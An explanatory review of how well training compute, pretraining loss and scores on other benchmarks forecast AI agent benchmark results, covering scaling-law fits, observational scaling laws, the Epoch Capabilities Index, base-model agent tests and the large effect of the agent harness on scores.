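# Whether Model Metrics and Scaling Fits Forecast AI Agent Performance

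## Models, harnesses and what a forecast of agent performance must predict

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files, searching the web or filling in forms. Developers and safety researchers measure agents on benchmarks, which are sets of multi-step tasks scored by outcome, and many of them want to predict the scores of agents that nobody has built yet. Most forecasts start from facts about the model alone, such as the computing power used to train it, its results on other tests, or its release date. But an agent's score also depends on the software around the model. Evaluating these forecasts therefore requires knowing both how well facts about the model predict an agent's score and how much one model's score changes when only the software changes.

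### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. In post-training, they train it further, for instance to follow instructions and work through problems. Training adjusts numbers called weights. Here, "model" means the weights after post-training together with the reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much working the model produces before it answers. According to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, a model on its own has no memory between calls. It can output a request to use a tool, but other software has to run the tool.

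That other software is the harness. Many researchers call it a scaffold, and usage has not settled. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs them, but notes that for products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "harness" means everything that isn't the model. The broad sense is more useful for asking what the weights contribute, and in that sense an agent is a model plus a harness. An evaluation harness is separate from the agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the infrastructure that hands out tasks, records the runs and grades them.

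Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, give a formal definition. A harness is three procedures, C, U and T, which operate on a state s. The state holds everything about the run so far: the history, the files, any plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. As long as T(s) = 0, the agent repeats three steps:

- c = C(s). The harness builds the context c, the text that the model receives.
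- a ~ π(· | c). The model produces an action a, drawn from its distribution of responses to that context.
- (o, s′) ~ U(· | s, a). The harness executes the action, collects the observation o and updates the state to s′.

When T(s) = 1, the run ends and a grader scores it between 0 and 1. The weights enter only in the middle step, through π.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a real repair task based on a bug report about SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The function kernS crashes on the string "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code uses the variable kern before giving it a value. An example of a harness is the simple one that Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) built for their tests in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. It gives the model a Bash shell, a Python shell and a file editor. It limits a run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens, and when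 the history no longer fits in the model's context window, it deletes the oldest messages except the instructions.

In one possible run, C combines the instructions, the three tool descriptions and the bug report. The model responds with a shell command that searches the code for kernS. U runs the command and adds the matching lines to the history. T checks the caps and confirms that none has been reached, so the loop repeats with the search results in the context. Over the next turns, the model reproduces the crash in the Python shell, edits the function so that kern always has a value, runs the example again and submits. After the submission, the grader runs tests that the agent never saw. One checks that kernS now returns 2*x/(x-1). Others passed before the edit and must still pass, so a repair that breaks something else gets no credit.

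The same weights could fail this task in a different harness, or in the same harness on another run. A long printout might push the message that showed the faulty line out of the context window, where another harness would have summarised the printout. An unhelpful error from the file editor might lead the model to repeat the same steps without progress. The cap might end the run one edit too early. When Wang and colleagues swap harnesses, they hold the tasks, model checkpoint, serving software, context window, time limit and set of random seeds fixed. Prompts, tool formats, retry rules, stopping rules and output limits all change with the harness. This division is sensible, but it means that changing the harness usually changes many things at once.

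Elicitation is effort put into the harness, the prompts and the inference budget (the computation a run may use) to bring out what a model can do. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their simple harness, while the best public agent known to use the same model scored 62.2%. They attribute the gap to top harnesses, which tend to give the model more tools, use more computation and build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for locating the bug and for writing tests. They therefore made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation.

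### The benchmarks that recur

SWE-bench Verified, the most heavily used benchmark in this literature, consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. Software developers screened the tasks for clarity and fair tests, but the benchmark is now compromised. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, which found material flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it probed could recall some of the original fixes or task texts, and it has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Older results remain useful for comparing harnesses, although memorised fixes may inflate all the scores.

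Scores reported under this benchmark's name can come from different setups. The SWE-bench site has a full leaderboard for various agents and a separate view that runs every model in one minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent. The maintainers warn that results from versions 1 and 2 of that harness are not necessarily comparable, because version 1 extracts commands from the model's text and version 2 uses structured tool calls. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers 484 of the 500 tasks, run in a harness that the group upgraded significantly in February 2026.

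Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, from compiling code to training models and configuring systems. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having an instruction, a sealed-off software environment, tests and a reference solution. The benchmark's makers also supply a reference harness, Terminus 2, that works with any model. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of 466 questions that are simple for people but require web browsing, tools and several steps of reasoning. The paper reported scores of 92% for people and 15% for GPT-4 with plugins.

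*CORE-Bench* (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name, in which an agent must reproduce the results of a published scientific paper using the paper's code and data. At the hardest level, the agent has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output, according to the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard*. The maintainers declared that level solved in December 2025 in a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

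The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs several benchmarks on shared infrastructure. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, including GAIA, CORE-Bench Hard and a reduced SWE-bench Verified, at a cost of about $40,000. Before HAL, researchers had tested four or more of those models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

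### Three things that "predict" can mean

A claim that a metric predicts agent scores can mean one of three things. The forecaster may have filled in a missing score, for example by estimating how a model would do on Terminal-Bench from its results on other tests and the scores of similar models. They may have extrapolated to a model stronger than any in the data. Or they may have extrapolated to a date, such as next January. A date forecast includes a stronger-model forecast, but it also requires predicting how strong models will be by then and making an assumption about the harness people will be using. The same applies to forecasts of the 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured in skilled human working time, at which an agent's chance of success is 50% according to a fitted curve.

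Researchers usually support a predictor by reporting a high in-sample R². R² is the share of the variation in scores that a fitted curve reproduces, and "in-sample" means that researchers compute it on the same models they used to fit the curve. A high value is some evidence that the curve can fill gaps between those models, but weak evidence for anything further, partly because R² depends on how widely the models' scores are spread. If true scores are spread evenly from 5 to 85 points and a predictor misses by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points, R² is about 0.96. If only the models within a 10-point band at the top are included, R² drops to 0.25, even though the predictor's typical error is the same. An R² near 1 may therefore mostly reflect the inclusion of some very weak models.

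Forecasters also can't tell from low scores alone where performance will level off. They commonly fit an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. While all the scores are still low, this curve looks almost the same as one that never levels off. The relation itself may also change. Pimpale and colleagues warn that their method might be too conservative because it leaves out the recent practice of using far more computation while a model works on a task.

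The better check is a held-out test, in which researchers fit the relation to some of the data and score its predictions on the rest. But the data they hold out must match the claim they want to make. Hiding a random tenth of the scores tests only how well the relation fills gaps, because models just as strong and just as recent stay in the fit. To test extrapolation in time, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, then predicted each later group from a fit to all the groups before it.

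Their results show that close fits to measures of a model's ability do not guarantee accurate forecasts of its benchmark scores. They first fitted straight lines from training compute or release date to two such measures: a single number summarizing several benchmark results, and an Elo rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers. All four lines had an R² above 0.91. They then used the measures to predict the benchmark scores of later leading models, with typical errors from 0.082 to 0.197 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest error came from using compute to predict the Elo rating and then the Elo rating to predict the scores. Predicting the scores directly from compute would have reduced that error to 0.119. The high R² values are compatible with these errors because the two concern different quantities, and the errors are noisy because there were few leading models to test on.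 They tested the method only on question-and-answer benchmarks and assumed that it carries over to agents.

Pimpale and colleagues count a model as leading, or on the frontier, if no model with an earlier date (or less compute, depending on the predictor) scored higher. They forecast the frontier because it determines what AI can automate at a given time. Unlike the average score, the top score can rise merely because more companies release models. For example, if the scores of new models are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of four will on average be about 10 points above the mean, and the best of sixteen about 18 points above.

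A predictor can also work better for one target than for the other. Across all models, predicting directly from release date gave a held-out error of 0.146, clearly worse than the 0.102 from compute. On the frontier, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.125 from release date and 0.119 from compute. This makes sense because companies release small, cheap models alongside their largest ones, and release date doesn't distinguish between them, whereas record-setting models tend to use the most compute and the best methods of their day.

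### Why good prediction and large harness effects can coexist

The harness can have a large effect on agent scores even when model metrics predict those scores well. The invented numbers below illustrate this. Five models each have a score from other tests, and each has run the same agent benchmark in two harnesses.

| Model | Score on other tests | Agent score, harness A | Agent score, harness B |
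|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 12 | 31 |
| Q | 20 | 21 | 44 |
| R | 30 | 33 | 52 |
| S | 40 | 41 | 70 |
| T | 50 | 52 | 69 |

In harness A, the other tests rank the agents perfectly, with a correlation of 0.999. In harness B, they reverse one pair, S and T, and the correlation is still 0.97. But moving from A to B raises every model's score by 17 to 29 points, and correlation ignores a shift that all the models share. A line fitted in harness A would therefore underpredict scores in harness B by 21 points on average, despite its nearly perfect fit.

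How much the weights appear to determine also depends on which models and harnesses the table includes. Averaged over both harnesses, the models span 39 points, from P to T, while the harness averages are 21 points apart, so the model appears to matter more. With only S and T, the two strongest models, the gap between models is 5 points and the gap between harnesses is 23. If harness B had been nearly identical to A, the harness would have seemed not to matter at all. A claim that the weights account for some share of the variance therefore means little unless its author names the models, harnesses and tasks it covers.

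Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness often matters more than the model. They restrict the claim to long tasks and frontier models of comparable ability, and exclude cases where one model is dramatically more capable than the rest. They also point out that testing every model in the same harness gives a clean ranking only under that harness. In the table, a leaderboard using harness A would put T first by 11 points, while one using harness B would put S first by one point.

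## Pretraining loss and training compute as predictors

Predicting an agent's score from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, takes three steps. More compute lowers the pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of text. A lower loss raises scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics or code, and a model that does better on those tests should make a better agent. The first step follows a fairly regular curve, at least within one developer's way of training models. The other two are much less reliable. The pretraining loss also doesn't reflect post-training, which matters a great deal for agents.

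### From compute to loss

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that much later work builds on:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the pretraining loss.
- N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nothing can predict text perfectly.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model. A sets its size, and α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows.
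- B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite data. B sets its size, and β sets how fast it shrinks as D grows.

Training takes roughly C = 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed C has to trade model size (N) against data (D). The best split satisfies αA/N^α = βB/D^β, and at that split A/N^α and B/D^β both shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so the exponent is about −0.15. Ten times more compute therefore removes about 30% of the loss above E. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Doubling both takes four times the compute and lowers the loss to 1.89.

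These constants hold for one training recipe. Better data, a better architecture or a better training method changes them, giving a lower loss for the same compute. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that such algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, although compute is still perhaps the most important resource for research. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and according to Kaplan, public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. An outsider who forecasts from compute can therefore misjudge the compute and also rely on an outdated relation between compute and loss.

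Loss can also depart from its trend over time. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (*Perplexity and Intelligence*). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to the 13 values. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the first line would have predicted about a seventh of the improvement that followed. The break may not be entirely real. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that it is an artefact of the measurement, according to the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). The blogger doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

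### Why losses from different labs are hard to compare

A loss is an average per token, and labs cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, for a total loss of 500. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the other cuts it into 200 longer ones, the models' losses are 2.0 and 2.5, although neither predicts the passage better. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. The problem can also arise between models from the same company. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this.

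Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI measured its models on code from its own private codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports figures from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, which can't be compared directly with the 1.94 in the example above. Kaplan answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but Anthropic also used its own code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, explains that readers can compare only the slopes of the two curves.

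A shared test text would help, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could assemble one fairly easily. They are more worried that a lab could distort the measure. In their example, a developer builds a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss on that text is infinite. An unusual tokenizer, or training a model to predict several tokens at once, could distort the measure more subtly, and it might be unclear whether a lab had made such a change to influence the number.

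Most labs don't publish their pretraining losses. Kaplan says that labs rarely share this kind of data, and Pachocki explains that competitors can use it to tell where a company stands. OpenAI decided that shared safety standards were worth giving competitors this information. Most forecasters outside the labs have therefore had to predict scores directly from estimated compute, without using loss as an intermediate step.

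### From loss to task scores

The usual way to turn loss into accuracy on a test is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

accuracy = c + (m − c) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here c is the accuracy of guessing, m is the highest accuracy the curve allows, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between them, and k controls how steep the curve is. Take an invented test with four answer choices, so that c = 0.25, and let m = 0.95, L₀ = 1.90 and k = 40. The model with a loss of 1.94 in the earlier example would then score 38%, and the one with four times the compute would score 67%. An outsider who overestimated the first model's compute fourfold would predict 67% for it instead of 38%. On this curve, every model with a loss above 2.05 scores within 0.2 percentage points of guessing. A researcher who had tested only such models would have almost no information about k or L₀, and so could not tell when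 accuracy would rise.

Some researchers use a simpler curve, y = a·e^(cx) + b, where y is the score, x is the loss, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Scores that follow this curve form a straight line when plotted against e^(cx), which makes them easy to extrapolate. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this happens across 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. As the loss fell on the other 28, scores either got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to use.

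The 39% figure is closer to the share of tasks for which a forecaster could safely extend a line from small models than to the share for which loss is informative at all. Lourie and colleagues classify a task as irregular if its scores jump, even when a sigmoid fits them well, because a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate from its flat part. They also note that models with the same loss tend to get the same task scores even when they differ in size or amount of data.

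That tendency depends on the data. In the earlier study, researchers trained some models on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader mix. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the two groups followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on programming languages, the C4 models seemed to do much better at any given loss. On CoQA, which tests reading through a series of questions, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which group looked better. This makes sense if C4 contains little code, since a model can be bad at predicting code and still follow a conversation.

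Small changes in a test can matter too. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The studies differed in several details, including the number of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed no trend in one of the studies, only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Those models had at most a billion weights, so none of this directly tests whether the step works at the scale of current leading models.

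*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stays the same, even when model size, architecture and tokenizer change. A lab can therefore learn a lot from loss when it compares its own models, all trained on similar data. An outsider comparing models from several labs is in the situation where Lourie and colleagues saw trends reverse. *Small-Scale Experiments* also concludes that better-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity of scaling on individual tasks but don't eliminate it.

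Even a lab with good loss data may not know which capabilities a model will have at a given loss. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI's model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and the company expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

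### Testing base models for agent ability

A base model is a model after pretraining and before post-training. If general tests of base models predicted agent scores, developers could choose between pretraining runs early and cheaply. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found that these tests predict agent scores poorly. The paper compared base models' scores on general tests with the finished versions' scores on agent benchmarks, and most of the correlations were negative. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

 

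The narrow range of scores on the general tests weakens these correlations, just as it lowers R². The developers reported the scores themselves, and small differences in how labs ran the tests can hide real differences between the models. The comparison shows that general tests can't rank strong recent models as agents, but they might still distinguish a strong model from a very weak one.

APTBench turns agent work into questions that a base model can answer. Qin, Xi and colleagues collected successful runs by people and agents, cut them off partway, and asked for the next step, either as a multiple-choice question or as text to complete. In one question about a bug fix, the right next plan is to rerun the script that reproduces the bug, and the wrong options are plans from later in the same run. The benchmark has 3,727 questions on software engineering and 2,255 on web research. Most prompts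 include three worked examples because base models follow instructions badly.

Qin and colleagues report that APTBench scores have a strong positive correlation with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, far stronger than that of the general tests. The correlation was even stronger when they removed the questions with the longest contexts, but they had already seen the agent scores, which weakens this evidence. GLM-4.5's results illustrate why removing those questions might help. Its base version scored 0 on writing the next command in a bug fix, probably because of trouble with the format or length of the prompt. That zero pulled its software average down to 40.3, below the 41.9 of its smaller sibling GLM-4.5-Air, even though the finished GLM-4.5 was among the best agents in the comparison.

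Part of the correlation may also come from familiarity with the same projects, because some of APTBench's questions come from SWE-bench Lite, which draws on the same collection of GitHub issues as SWE-bench Verified. Labs that put agent data into pretraining probably also work harder on agents in post-training, so APTBench could predict agent scores across labs without helping a lab choose among its own base models.

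The results suggest that the choice of data can matter more than size. Qwen3-4B averaged 38.8 on the software questions, while SmolLM3-3B, a model of similar size, averaged 24.3. Seed-OSS-36B scored 49.9, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights. Qin and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to whether developers prepared the pretraining data with agents in mind. That is plausible, but the models also differ in how much data they saw and in other details of training. For more direct evidence, they cite work such as Su and colleagues' *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025), which introduced the AgentFounder model. In this work, developers continue pretraining an existing base model on agent data and get better agents. In the loss formula, D is the number of tokens, regardless of their content.

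A year after APTBench, a team with some of the same members ran base models directly as agents. Their method, ASAP, is described in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The base model receives a text log of the first three steps of a post-trained model's run and continues from there for up to 30 steps. The harness executes each command and adds the result to the log. If the model submits without having edited anything, or keeps repeating an action, it gets one short hint.

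The six base models tested solved between 7% and 38% of SWE-bench Verified tasks per attempt in the SWE-agent harness, and between 4% and 39% in OpenHands. The models ranked similarly in both harnesses, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But the scores depend heavily on elicitation. On a sample of 100 tasks, Qwen3.5-35B solved 33% with the standard log format and only 4% with the stricter JSON format. It solved 24% without the three opening steps. A base model's agent ability, like a finished model's, therefore depends on more than its weights.

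ASAP also detected changes that barely showed up in conventional tests. The team followed one of its own models through five stages of pretraining. Over the last third of stages 1, 3 and 4, the share of tasks solved rose by 2.2, 4.4 and 1.1 points, while the average on conventional tests changed by 0.25, 0.09 and −0.13. The 1.1-point gain could be chance, because with 4,000 runs per checkpoint, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of up to about 1 point. In stage 2, by contrast, the data included question-and-answer material, and the conventional average rose by 2.3 points while ASAP rose by only 0.7.

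The share of tasks solved rose most in stage 3, from 10% to 27%, when the developers first added data resembling agent runs. They lengthened the training context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens at the same time, so the new data may not explain the whole gain. In the logs from the end of stage 2, 97% of the model's tool calls were already valid, but only 36% of its runs produced a patch that could be applied to the code. In stage 3, the share of runs producing such a patch rose to 64%, and the model edited and tested code on its own much more often. A test that scores only final answers to short questions would not detect these changes.

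Whether ASAP predicts the scores of finished agents is still an open question. Qin and colleagues gave four of the base models the same light fine-tuning on 70,000 examples and tested them again:

| Model | Base model, % solved | After fine-tuning, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B | 7.1 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2 | 37.5 |

The order stayed the same, and the correlation between the two columns is 0.97. But with four models, the orders would match by chance one time in 24, and the team treats the result only as a consistency check. The fine-tuning also shrank the differences between models. Qwen3.5-9B's lead over Gemma fell from 15 points to 6, so much of the original gap probably came from how easily each model adopted an agent's routine.

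### What post-training changes

Full post-training can change the gap between models much more. As base models, MiMo-V2.5 and Qwen3.5-35B solved 38% and 34% of SWE-bench Verified tasks under ASAP. Their finished versions solved 74% and 49%, which widened MiMo's lead to 25 points. The finished models ran in the original SWE-agent harness, without ASAP's opening steps, so the gains don't reflect post-training alone. Still, both finished models were about twice as likely as their base versions to revise their code properly after a failed test, and the share of runs in which MiMo left its patch empty fell from 35% to 2%.

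Post-training may mostly make a base model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. This fits the results for Qwen3.5-35B, whose base version solved 56% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, more than the finished version solved in a single attempt. It fits MiMo less well, because the base version reached only 59% in eight attempts, compared with 74% for the finished model, although the 30-step limit may have lowered the base version's score.

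Much of modern post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a good grade. Pretraining loss, by design, does not measure what a model learns this way. Kaplan accepts that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argues that it does not capture the effect of later training. The figures below, which oaoage took from Kaplan's article, compare the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on AECI, an index of general capability.

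| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet their scores are 22 points apart. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, by a margin that took OpenAI more than a year to gain at its pre-2026 pace, yet it scores 12 points below o3. On a smaller scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan chose these cases to make a point, so they don't show how weak the relation between loss and score is on average, but they include some of the most important models of their time. *Don't Worry About the Vase* likewise notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,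 almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning.

In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but two indices of model capability, ECI and MCI, stayed on their earlier trends, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR's researchers hypothesize that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which the loss doesn't measure.

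It is unclear how far post-training can go without better pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, agents could keep improving for some time while pretraining loss stayed flat. Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by using the benchmark scores of finished models instead of loss, because those scores already include the effects of post-training. This approach is known as observational scaling laws.

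## Scores on other benchmarks as predictors

Observational scaling laws need only test scores, which outsiders can look up or measure. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) introduced the method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* to find one relation that would hold across developers. An ordinary scaling fit needs several models that share a training recipe, but most families of open models have only three to five.

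### From a table of scores to a forecast

The method starts from a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each test. Ruan and colleagues used 77 base models from 21 families and eight tests, including MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), and HumanEval (short programming problems).

They then reduced the eight columns to three with principal component analysis. A principal component is a weighted sum of the columns. The first component uses the weights that make the models differ on it as much as possible, and each later component does the same for the variation that is left. If all the tests rise and fall together, the first component captures almost all of the variance. In this table it captured nearly 80%, and the top three captured about 97%. The first component was roughly an average of all the tests, and the others emphasised mathematics and code.

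The next step links the components to compute. For a model m from family f, trained with C_m operations,

S_m ≈ θ_f log(C_m) + ν_f

Here S_m is the model's set of three component values, θ_f is how much the family gains each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor, and ν_f is the family's starting level. For the first component, this line had an R² above 0.9 within each family. The constants differ between families because some developers get more ability from the same compute. A forecaster who already has a model's test scores needs this step only to predict how a larger model from the same family would perform.

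Finally, a sigmoid turns the components into a score on the target benchmark:

score = (1 − h) + h·σ(β·S_m + α), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The fit chooses the weights β, the constant α and the scale h, which is usually 1 or just below. Each component is a weighted sum of tests, so the part in brackets also has a version in terms of the tests themselves. For AgentBench, a collection of agent tasks, it is

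2.34 MMLU + 0.82 ARC-C + 0.32 HellaSwag + 0.54 Winogrande + 0.60 TruthfulQA − 0.42 GSM8K + 2.63 HumanEval − 6.37

with all scores between 0 and 1. GPT-4's scores give about −0.5, which corresponds to a predicted AgentBench score of 0.38. With ten points less on HumanEval, the prediction would be 0.32. HumanEval also has the largest weight for AgentBoard, another collection of agent tasks. But GSM8K's weight there is 2.28 instead of −0.42, so the individual weights probably shouldn't be taken too seriously.

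### The original test on agents

Ruan and colleagues list 27 chat models for the agent test, from Dolly-v2 to GPT-4. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a later paper on filling gaps in score tables, counts 22 in the prediction task itself. On each benchmark, Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models and fitted the curve to the rest. The held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. These scored more than 10 points above the models in the fit, and Ruan and colleagues describe the predictions as accurate. They plot the errors but give no summary figure, and three held-out scores are probably too few to support much of one. When they held out 20% of the AgentBench models instead, the predictions were somewhat too low.

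This extrapolates from weaker to stronger models, which many later studies don't attempt. But the range was narrow, since GPT-4 was the strongest model and most of the open models solved fewer than half of the HumanEval problems. The harnesses were also simple. The team published its formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 new models. The components generally predicted performance better than compute did, but the reported checks covered tasks such as arithmetic, word puzzles and science questions, not the two agent benchmarks.

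Newer data support a weaker version of the idea. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks, compared 20 models' results on MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with their success as customer-service agents in the retail tasks of τ²-bench. The rank correlation was 0.60, which typically means that the model with the higher test results is also the better agent in about 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

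Models with the same general score can perform differently as agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested a fitted equation on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, none of which were used to fit it. All three scored 75 on the Intelligence Index, a summary of general ability, but they performed differently as single agents. The paper concludes that the index predicts well within a family of models but may not be directly comparable between vendors.

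### Item-response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ruan and colleagues had an almost complete table, with less than 1% of the scores missing. Tables that cover several years of models have far more gaps, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and adopt new ones. Item-response theory, which comes from educational testing, can compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar approach to models, and Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The central formula is

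score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

- C_m is the capability of model m.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* page compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with an index score of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. The index's units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When it launched the index, Epoch AI noted that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

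Ho and colleagues estimated all the model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit does not use release dates or compute. The scores cover less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but the fit can still compare two models that share no benchmark, as long as other models connect them. For example, if one model was tested on an old benchmark, another on a new one, and a third on both, the third model's scores show how much harder the new benchmark is. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the current index uses 41 benchmarks and gives a range of plausible values for each model.

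To predict a missing score, a forecaster estimates C_m from the model's other results and puts it into the formula. The formula's average R² was 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 on those with more than 25. These figures measure how well one number per model reproduces the scores, most of which were also used in the fit. The difficulty of newer benchmarks is harder to estimate because few models do well on them at first, so most of the data lie on the flat bottom of the sigmoid. Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

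The formula did not fit every benchmark well. On SWE-bench Verified, it predicted too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which tests understanding of images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimised for different things.

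On their scale, GPT-4, the strongest model in Ruan and colleagues' original agent test, is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, in units that Epoch AI later rescaled. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so the gap between the two is almost two years of progress.

### Predicting agent scores from selected test questions

A benchmark's average score may obscure the questions that best indicate agent ability. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) looked for those questions in 19 ordinary benchmarks. It used the scores of 14 recent models on four agent benchmarks: GAIA, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal (which includes bug reports with images) and SWT-bench (in which agents write tests that expose a bug). All the agent scores came from one harness, OpenHands.

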